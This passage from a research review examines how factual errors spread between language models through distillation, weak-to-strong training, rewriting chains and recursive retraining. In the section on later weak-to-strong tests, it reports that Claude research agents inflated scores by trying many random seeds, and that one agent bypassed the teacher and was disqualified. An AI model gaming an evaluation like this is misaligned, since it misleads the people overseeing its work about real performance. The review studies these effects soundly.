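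This result doesn't contradict the adviser audit, because the teacher had a different role. Gemini wrote the adviser's training text, errors included. Here, two of the three students trained only on text by people, and the teacher just indicated which other words would have been plausible. The third, a Llama 2 model, also trained on some of its teacher's answers. The tasks differed too, because a summariser is given the facts, whereas an adviser has to recall them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test recall. They warn that a student may inherit a poor teacher's hallucinations.

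The two studies also used different baselines. Hosen compared the student with the model before any fine-tuning, while Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a model that had the same fine-tuning without a teacher. Since fine-tuning can make a model less accurate, a student could do better than Nguyen and colleagues' baseline and still be less reliable than the model it started from.

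## Experiments in which students outperform their teachers

A student trained only on its teacher's output can become more accurate than the teacher. Researchers have observed this with chess moves, with classification tasks such as telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, and with invented facts that many writers got wrong in different ways. How far this applies to real facts that the teacher gets wrong depends on where the student could get the right answer.

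### Chess learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models from scratch on games from the chess site Lichess, using games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The players were people, but they acted as teachers because the models learned to predict their moves. The models were given each game only as a string of move notation, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

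Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays the move it rates most probable, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. Another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 takes about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. The models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures.

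Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. In games by the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Those may be the positions where weak players blunder. These blunders average out if different players make different ones.

The model with a cap of 1500 did not outplay its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too uniform, since players in the higher-capped sets chose from a narrower range of moves in the same position. They could measure this range only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle game. The two successful models also levelled off near 1500, so that may be about the highest rating such a small model can reach without seeing a board.

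After about 15 moves, most positions are unique, so the model can't choose the most common move among players who faced the same position. It must pool moves from similar positions, as the digit classifiers pooled similar images. This isn't possible with birthdays, because one person's birthday is unrelated to another's.

### Combining what different writers know

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a student can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, which they demonstrated with their simulated writers of fictional facts, the student averages out the writers' scattered errors. Skill selection applies when different writers are reliable on different topics. In skill generalization, the student answers a question that none of the writers could.

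To test selection, the researchers divided the fictional facts into 5,000 topics and gave each writer correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of all facts. The writers mostly kept to the topics they knew. With enough writers, the student's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the writers kept more strictly to their own topics. This suggests that synthetic data can be better when teachers leave out facts they don't know. If a teacher that doesn't know Marta Oldenkott's birth date omits it, the few documents that give the correct date compete with fewer wrong ones.

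The test of generalization used questions that combine two facts known to different writers. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born when one writer knew only who the founder was and another knew only that person's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts, along with 80,000 combined facts whose two parts were known to the same writer. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that spanned two writers, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer of the right type. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's accuracy to over 60%. Because the writers made no mistakes, the experiment shows that a student can connect facts from separate sources, but not that it can correct errors in them.

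### Strong students with weak teachers

A student can also outperform a single teacher if the student is the more capable model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

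They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here A is accuracy on a test with known answers, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only equals its teacher has a PGR of zero. PGR doesn't measure the absolute size of the gain. With a teacher at 88% and the same ceiling, a PGR of 50% would be a gain of one percentage point.

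Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; can exceed 40% when teacher and student are close in size |
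| Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

The students still copied some mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some wrong answers. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the teacher's labels would reduce the PGR to zero.

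They reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. A student that had learned Oldenkott's correct birth year from her obituary might keep it under this training, though the term would also preserve the student's misconceptions.

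Larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that larger models absorb planted falsehoods at least as strongly as smaller ones. The results may differ because a small model's labelling mistakes can follow an irregular pattern that is hard to learn, whereas a planted fact is a single claim repeated in thousands of documents. Burns and colleagues did find larger gains when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

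### How a student corrects a label

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute a student's ability to correct its teacher's errors to the way the student groups similar examples. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's numerical representations of the reviews.

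Suppose a review describes a film as an incredible waste of time, and the rule labels it positive because it contains "incredible". The student's representation places it close to other scathing reviews, many of which the rule labelled correctly because they contained "horrible". To reproduce the mistake, the student would have to misclassify some of those reviews too, which would increase its training loss. A student that only counted words could copy the rule exactly, including its mistakes, by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible".

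For a student that always gives a review and its paraphrases the same label, their bound on the error rate simplifies to

$$e \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where e is the student's error rate, d is how often it disagrees with the teacher, and α is the teacher's error rate. The number c measures how closely the wrongly labelled reviews are connected to the correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large set containing half of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. (The bound also requires that the student not disagree with the teacher too often.) It guarantees an improvement on the teacher when d is smaller than 1.5cα.

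| Reviews the rule labelled | Teacher's error | Measured c | 1.5cα | Student's disagreement with teacher | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 25% | 29% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, as the bound would suggest. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. It also classified reviews that contained neither word, or both equally often, although it had trained on none of these. It misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang and colleagues explain this in the same way, since an unlabelled review has labelled neighbours.

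A student's error also depends on what the student can represent. For students that fit a linear function, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) splits the teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. Its total error is the inherited part plus whatever part of the truth it cannot represent. In one example, two teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other produces a student with an error of 6. A language model can represent the statement that Oldenkott was born in 1908, so this kind of filter would not remove it.

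### Later tests and limits

Recent experiments support the idea that similar examples help a student find its teacher's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of its model Claude searched for better ways to train a strong student on a weak teacher's labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%, while the Claude agents reached 97%.

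In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe one of the agents' methods, which kept only half of the training examples, favouring those whose teacher label matched the labels of their neighbours in the student's representation. It achieved a PGR of 75%. The method applies the theory from Lang and colleagues almost directly.

The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. In a fairer test, the researchers applied the best method to tasks the agents had not used to develop it. The PGR was 94% for checking solutions to mathematics problems and 47% for checking code. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

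A mismatch between the teacher's training data and the student's can entirely remove the student's gain over the teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of cows, which photographs usually show in pastures, and camels, usually in deserts. A teacher may learn to rely partly on the background. Given enough labels, the student always outperforms the teacher if animals in unusual settings are equally common in both sets of training data, but if the shares differ, it may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. The proof covers a simplified regression problem, but experiments with real image classifiers followed the same pattern. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about recovered some of the lost gain.

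Too much training can also limit how far a student outperforms its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed small image networks and found that, when data is plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can lose that benefit later. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

### Does the teacher deserve the credit?

A strong student has already learned a lot in pretraining, so the teacher's labels may do little more than show it what the task is. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that questions similar to those in their science test were very likely in the pretraining data. With only five correctly answered examples in the prompt, their largest models were nearly as accurate on many tasks as they were after full fine-tuning, so they already had most of the knowledge they needed.

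Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining directly. They took 154 versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The task was to predict which replies people judged more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions did worse than the teacher. Later versions outperformed it, and accuracy then levelled off as pretraining continued.

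Pretraining is especially important in this design because Yao and colleagues froze the student and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student could not learn useful features it lacked. Even so, the result agrees with what the Claude agents found. One of their methods relied heavily on what the student would have answered without any training. It worked for mathematics, with a PGR of 75%, but made results worse for code, where the student's own answers were much weaker. Anthropic disqualified an entry in which one agent dropped the teacher on the mathematics task and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct.

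Pretraining cannot explain every gain. The chess models had no pretraining. Abreu and colleagues used a pretrained model, but they tested it on fictional facts, so pretraining could not have supplied the answers. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows mathematically that a wide network with random features can beat the narrower one that teaches it. In the most favourable case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. For other targets, the gain is smaller or absent.

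Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a newer model pretrained on images without labels. The student clearly outperformed AlexNet. It cannot have memorised the labels in pretraining, but it had learned visual features that made the categories easier to separate.

Even when pretraining matters, the teacher can also contribute knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and looks for an explanation in the differences between what the two models know. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of questions, leaving room for the student to reach 75%. That room shrinks as the models make more of their errors on the same questions.

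The objection therefore holds for only some gains. A student can beat its teacher without pretraining when the teacher's errors are scattered or the task has a pattern to learn. An isolated fact that the teacher always gets wrong meets neither condition.

### A date with no other source

Suppose the teacher's biographies always give Oldenkott's birth date as 3 June 1908, and the student has no other text about her. If the teacher would write the same biographies whether her real birth date was 3 June 1908 or 9 May 1911, the student would receive the same training and give the same answers in both cases, so it could not be right in both. A larger student, a different loss or a lower temperature would not help, because none of them adds information about her real birth date. Li and Cai use a similar pair of cases to prove that unlabelled data alone is not always enough to determine which of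 two teachers a student should rely on more.

This limit is an inference, since none of these studies tested a single wrong date, but it fits the conditions under which their students succeeded. Every paraphrase of the question about Oldenkott's birth has the same wrong answer in the training data, so the student has no similar examples with correct labels, like those that corrected the errors in the film reviews. Most weak-to-strong tasks also have only two possible answers, so a student that rejects a wrong label is left with the right one. A student that rejected 1908 would still have to choose among dozens of plausible years.

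A student is more likely to get a fact right despite its teacher's error if the correct fact appears elsewhere in its training data, such as in an obituary. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for small networks that training on a weak teacher's output can draw out knowledge from pretraining. However, their proof concerns a task the teacher has specialised in, not a fact it gets wrong.

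The student might also be able to infer the date. A newspaper report of her 40th birthday party in 1951 would imply that she was born in 1911. The student would have to combine the two pieces of information and give the result instead of a date that its training data stated many times. Abreu and colleagues' students answered only about a third of two-step questions correctly when they did not write out the steps, and they had no false answer to overcome.

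A student's other information may reveal an error without providing the correct fact. If the teacher had given Oldenkott's birth year as 1980, a student with information about her papers from the 1930s could rule out that year but still not determine the correct one.

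## Experiments that pass text from model to model without retraining

A false date can enter a student model's training data even if the original source was right. One model might summarise Marta Oldenkott's obituary, a second might translate the summary, and a third might expand the translation into a biography. Any of the three could change the year 1911 from the obituary to another year. Researchers study this process with transmission chains, in which each model rewrites the previous model's output.

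The method comes from research on human memory. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, and the next person did the same with that version. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) cites Bartlett among the evidence that retelling makes stories simpler and more alike. Bartlett's participants had to remember the story, whereas a model has the whole previous text in its prompt.

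Ghafouri and Ferrara write one step of a chain as

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t \mid C)$$

where s_t is the text after t steps, C is an instruction that stays the same throughout, and T is the model, which samples a new text. Each step is a fresh call, so the model has no record of earlier versions, and its parameters never change. If a wrong year appears at the end of such a chain, it must have come from the rewriting. (Training a new model on the final text could add further errors.)

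### Facts replaced and facts dropped

For *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news report through Thai. The report was about a lorry that shed a load of slabs on a bend and wrecked a passing car:

| Round trips | Who paid or received money | What the figure of 50,000 referred to |
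|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lorry driver, as a fine | Value of the car, in pounds |
| 2 | Lorry driver, as a fine | Maximum value of the car, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus, as a fine | The fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A bus, as compensation | The compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car, as compensation | The compensation, in dollars |

By the fiftieth round trip, an explosion had also been added to the story. The number 50,000 was still there at every step, so someone who checked only for that number could have thought the report was intact. In the bushfire study, by contrast, the false story often remained but its number was lost.

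A chain can also lose facts without adding false ones. This does less harm in training, because a student model can't inherit a false claim from a missing detail. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, then had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass the article on 100 times. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 details (34%) survived. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50, which the researchers take as evidence that the model deleted details instead of replacing them. The count of surviving details isn't enough to show this, because an altered figure would presumably also count as lost.

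The two experiments measured different things. Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore, a method that splits a text into single claims and has a judge model check each one against a reference, in this case the original text. If O is the set of claims in the original and F is the set in the final text, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|O \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|O \cap F|}{|O|}$$

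FActScore measures precision, while counting surviving details measures recall. Suppose a biography of Oldenkott makes ten true claims. If a chain keeps four and drops six, precision is 100% and recall is 40%. If it keeps four and replaces the other six with falsehoods, both are 40%. A student model trained on the shorter text would learn less about her, but one trained on the altered text could learn six false claims.

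Some kinds of detail survived much more often than others. The city's name survived to the end of every library chain, and the city council's name survived in half of them. About 35% of dates and 30% of vote counts survived. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within a few steps. These figures come from one article, and several categories contained only one detail, so the exact survival rates may not apply to other texts.

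The loss of hedges could turn a teacher's guess into a statement of fact, but a separate experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara suggests that overconfident text can also become more cautious as tentative text becomes firmer. They passed on ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. "Oldenkott may have been born in 1908" might therefore lose some of its doubt, while "Oldenkott was undoubtedly born in 1908" might gain some.

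Readers may not notice which facts a chain has removed. In the same research, people rated texts from the ends of chains as more credible and polished than the originals but recalled the facts less well. A person screening training text by how it reads could prefer the version with fewer facts.

### Early losses and stable endpoints

Only about nine of the 26 details in the library article were left after 20 steps, and the number barely changed afterwards. If every step kept each detail with the same probability p, the expected share left after n steps would be pⁿ. For 34% to remain after 100 steps, p would have to be about 98.9%, and 21 details would still be there after 20 steps. The details must therefore have differed in how easily they were lost. A summary of a city's library plans can omit a quotation much more easily than it can omit the city, and once mostly essential details remain,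 further rewriting removes little.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as models repeatedly rewrote them. They use the term "attractors" for the values these properties move towards. A text can reach an attractor and still be false. The moderate level of certainty in the sweetener experiment is one such attractor.

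Whether a chain settles also depends on how the model chooses its words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. Under greedy decoding, the same input gives almost the same output, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats itself. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer.

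Mohamed and colleagues found a corresponding effect on facts when Llama repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature close to zero, factuality fell slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and did not level off. A low temperature therefore limits further damage, but it also preserves any mistake the model makes before the text stops changing.

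Losses can also level off because almost all the facts disappeared early, rather than because a core of them survived. This happened in Mohamed and colleagues' most complicated chain, which sent each article through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order before returning it to English, with Llama or Mistral 7B chosen at random for each translation. Each round involved five translations, so the text had been translated 50 times after ten rounds. By then, the original article supported only 5.4% of the claims in the text, and after 100 rounds it supported 4%.

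### Few errors, but large ones

An average decline can conceal large differences between documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cookery and music notation. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with a second edit that should undo it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the same model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The score after k edits is

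$$\mathrm{RS}@k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where s is the original document, ŝ_{k/2} is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity designed for the field. In a recipe, replacing 200 g of butter with 0.2 kg costs nothing, but replacing it with 800 g lowers the score sharply.

The table gives average scores for six of the models, where 100 is a perfect reconstruction. A critical failure is a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

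| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models' scores fell by an average of 25% after 20 edits. The score counts missing content as well as false statements, and gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so this drop doesn't mean that a quarter of the statements were false. The loss also varied between documents. Critical failures caused at least 80% of the total loss, and most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none.

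Such uneven damage is easy to miss in a spot check. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips, so a developer who checked ten random documents after one round trip would have about an even chance of finding no critical failures. A good result after one round trip also doesn't guarantee a good result later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but they were 16 points apart after 20.

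Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption by counting the elements in each document, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps. They attributed any drop in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best models mainly corrupted it. A better rewriter may therefore do less damage overall, but a larger share of that damage could be false statements that a student model can learn.

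The losses depended heavily on the material. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly but did worse on ordinary prose and specialised formats. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving four GPT models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points, though the researchers used only a basic set of tools. In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 after 100 edits and was still declining, though more slowly than at first.

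These scores go out of date quickly. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT 4o in the test and scored almost five times as high, so models released since then may well lose less. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) states that the work aimed to develop better ways to evaluate long tasks. More recent research still reports losses between models on a different task, delegating search questions to other models. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found that these systems repeatedly failed because questions were distorted or information was lost between the models.

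### Task, instruction and model

One experiment found almost no loss of facts. For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) generated short work briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as deadlines, budgets and the names of people responsible. A model was told to reproduce the complete message and passed each brief on six times. After each step, a strong model, called separately, answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

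Zeng tried five formats, from free prose to lists of labelled values. With DeepSeek-V4-flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every format. When Zeng also instructed the model to keep every number and name exactly in ordinary prose, all of them survived. With a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, only 61% to 82% survived, depending on the format. The task was the same, so the difference came from the models or from how Zeng ran them, since the small one was also compressed to save memory.

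Model ability also helps explain the translation results. Mistral lost facts faster than Llama in nearly every comparison. On news articles, both models lost facts roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. How reliably a model rewrites text can therefore depend on the language.

The instruction also matters. Ghafouri and Ferrara told their model to share "the important parts" of the text, so dropping a quotation was a reasonable way to comply, whereas Zeng asked for everything. This difference could explain much of the gap between 34% and 97%, although Zeng's chains were also much shorter. Mohamed and colleagues varied the instruction within one experiment and found that Llama preserved more facts when they told it not to add, omit or change any detail.

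*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) provides another direct test by repeating an experiment by Liu and others (2025), in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message as accurately as possible. When agents weren't asked to be accurate, the message moved away from its original meaning significantly faster. The paper also reports no significant difference between these agents and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but this is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike, because the estimated difference was large but very uncertain. The test also measured similarity in meaning, which can barely detect a change of date from 1911 to 1908.

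Some tasks make errors more likely even with a strict instruction. A model can pass on a brief by copying each fact, but to reorganise a ledger it has to decide where every entry belongs. Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying content caused more damage than local edits. Zeng argues that models lose many facts only when they have to transform the content or are too weak to copy it. Extra work alone had little effect. When Zeng had the strong model analyse which part of each brief was most urgent before passing it on, the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points.

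The format had a larger effect on the small model. When told to write ordinary prose and keep every detail, it preserved 96% of facts at the first step but lost another 14.5 points over the next five. When told to use JSON (a structured format) with six fixed headings, it preserved only 80% at the first step but lost just 4.7 points after that. The small model had trouble sorting facts into the headings, but it kept most of the facts it had sorted.

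### Whether later models repair an error

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. To test this, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third step and continued the chain for three more steps, alongside a copy that kept the correct name. Depending on the format, the false name survived in 83% to 100% of chains and the correct name in 86% to 100%. The error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

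Zeng inserted errors only into chains that used the small model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would have detected them. Nothing in the brief indicated the correct name, so no model could have restored it by reading the brief. The strong model kept nearly all the facts it received, so it would probably have kept a plausible false name too.

An inequality that Geng and colleagues use makes this limit precise. If X and Y are two probability distributions over texts, and P is the effect of one round of rewriting, then

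$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(XP \,\|\, YP) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X \,\|\, Y)$$

Suppose a teacher model writes a biography from an obituary that gives Oldenkott's birth year as either 1911 or 1908. For each year, there is a distribution of biographies the teacher might write. Rewriting the biographies can reduce the difference between the two distributions but never increase it. If the teacher leaves out the year and nothing else in the text depends on it, the two distributions are the same, and neither a later model nor a student trained on the biographies can recover the year from them.

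Ghafouri and Ferrara's results fit this limit. At the end of each chain, they asked the model to present the text to a human reader, and the average number of surviving details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. A model could add a missing birth date from memory, but with the usual risk of hallucination when it generates freely.

Repair is more plausible when an error conflicts with something else in the text, a case Zeng did not test. Suppose a biography says Oldenkott was born in 1908 and celebrated her 40th birthday in 1951. A capable model might notice the conflict and change the birth year to 1911. But it might instead change "40th" to "43rd", which would make the biography consistent and remove the only sign of the mistake.

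## Retraining over several generations

A student model can later become a teacher, when a developer uses it to write training text for the next model. If its own teacher wrongly gave Marta Oldenkott's birth year as 1908, the student may repeat that year in the new text and add mistakes of its own. Errors could build up this way from one generation of models to the next. This differs from a transmission chain, where models never train on the text they pass along.

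### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose that in each generation a share *a* of the true claims becomes false and a share *c* of the false claims becomes true again. If x_t is the false share after t generations, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-c)\,x_t + a\,(1-x_t), \qquad x^* = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

The false share moves towards x*, where new errors and corrections balance. If a corpus starts with no false claims and *a* is 3%, then without correction about 26% of its claims (1 − 0.97¹⁰) are false after ten generations, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. If each generation also corrects 20% of the false claims, the share levels off near 13%.

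The recursion gives every claim the same chance of correction, although a famous date appears in many independent documents and Oldenkott's appears in one obituary. If half of all claims had a correction rate of 20% and the rest had none, the correctable claims would level off near 13% false while the others kept getting worse. The recursion also leaves out claims that models drop and facts that change in the real world. Finally, it assumes that every generation makes new mistakes at the same rate, but if all the models in a lineage got the same dates wrong, most of the errors would appear in the first generation.

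### Factual accuracy in laboratory loops

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, that rare content disappears in such loops. Following that finding, much of the research measures fluency or variety. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, instead measured answers to factual questions. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 8,000 passages of 64 tokens each, for up to 15 generations. The previous model wrote 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages by continuing Wikipedia text, and the rest came straight from Wikipedia. Their test had 100 questions on each of five subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

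Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, the models keep their knowledge. In the second, they still answer in the right format but are wrong more often. In the third, they no longer follow the instructions, and their accuracy falls to about the 25% expected from guessing. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the second stage began only in later generations. With 50% it began around the middle of the run, and with 100% it began early and led to the third stage. Models in the second stage could be very confident in wrong answers. On one question about the Spanish conquest of the Americas, the lineage with 25% synthetic text gave the right answer a probability of 0.945 in generation 4, but gave a wrong one 0.936 in generation 6 and 0.982 in generation 10.

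Using Wikipedia passages related to religion slowed the loss on religion questions from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per generation. Over 15 generations, that reduces the total loss from about 13 points to less than one. The benefit did not extend to other subjects.

Although accuracy fell, these results do not show that the models learned specific false claims from their predecessors, because Keisha and colleagues did not look for the wrong answers in the generated passages. Some of the decline may not be lost knowledge, since its timing depended on the prompt. On US history questions, accuracy fell to chance by about generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer.

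In one experiment, the larger of two models lost less accuracy. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, trained two OLMo-2 models for three rounds, each time on a billion tokens of the model's own text. When the models generated this text without a prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google users, fell from 29.0 to 26.0, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 34.5 to 33.0. One round on the same amount of curated text from the OLMo-2 developers' corpus slightly raised both scores, so extra training alone doesn't explain the losses.

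### A world of known facts

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, came closer to tracking individual claims. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. A program wrote fresh text that always gave the current city, mentioning the best-known people hundreds of times and the most obscure half about once each. Le then trained a small model, OPT-125m, for ten generations on mixtures of fresh text and the previous model's text. In some lineages, each generation started from the original pretrained model, and in others, from the previous generation's parameters.

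The table gives the average accuracy over generations 6 to 10. In the last two columns, 40% of the people moved between generations, and the figures in brackets are the share of answers that named a person's former city.

| Fresh text | Nobody moves, restarted | Nobody moves, continued | 40% move, restarted | 40% move, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% | 4% (10%) | 9% (20%) |
| 30% | 19% | 65% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) |
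| 50% | 32% | 81% | 23% (7%) | 46% (19%) |

Models trained only on fresh text scored about 55% when nobody moved and 53% when 40% of people did. Continuing training from earlier parameters helped in both cases, because each generation could add new facts to those already learned, but it also preserved more outdated answers.

An outdated answer is a false claim with a known origin, so these figures come closer than any others here to measuring inherited error over generations. But the claims were true when the program first wrote them. A hallucinated date might spread the same way, but Le did not test that.

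When nobody moves, Le's mathematical model has the same form as the recursion above, if one counts every fact a model doesn't know as false. Let φ be the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, and σ the chance that generated text preserves a fact the previous model knew. Then

$$c = \varphi, \qquad a = (1-\varphi)(1-\sigma)$$

The example with rates of 3% and 20% therefore describes a lineage in which fresh text supplies a fifth of the facts and generated text preserves about 96% of what the previous model knew. Le estimated φ and σ from the restarted lineages in which nobody moved, then used them to predict accuracy when people did move. For people mentioned a few times per corpus, the predictions were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The method failed for the best-known people, for whom accuracy barely fell, and worked poorly for the continued lineages.

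### Replacing old text or adding to it

If developers replace the old corpus with generated text, only the first model can learn from Oldenkott's obituary, and later models cannot recover a birth year that the first model gets wrong or leaves out. If developers add generated text to the old corpus instead, every later model can still learn from the obituary.

The difference can be large even without any correction. Suppose each generation adds a batch of text the size of the original corpus. The model that writes it reproduces the false share of its own training data and also corrupts a share *a* of the true claims. After t batches, the false share F_t of the whole corpus is given by

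$$1 - F_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{a}{k+1}\right)$$

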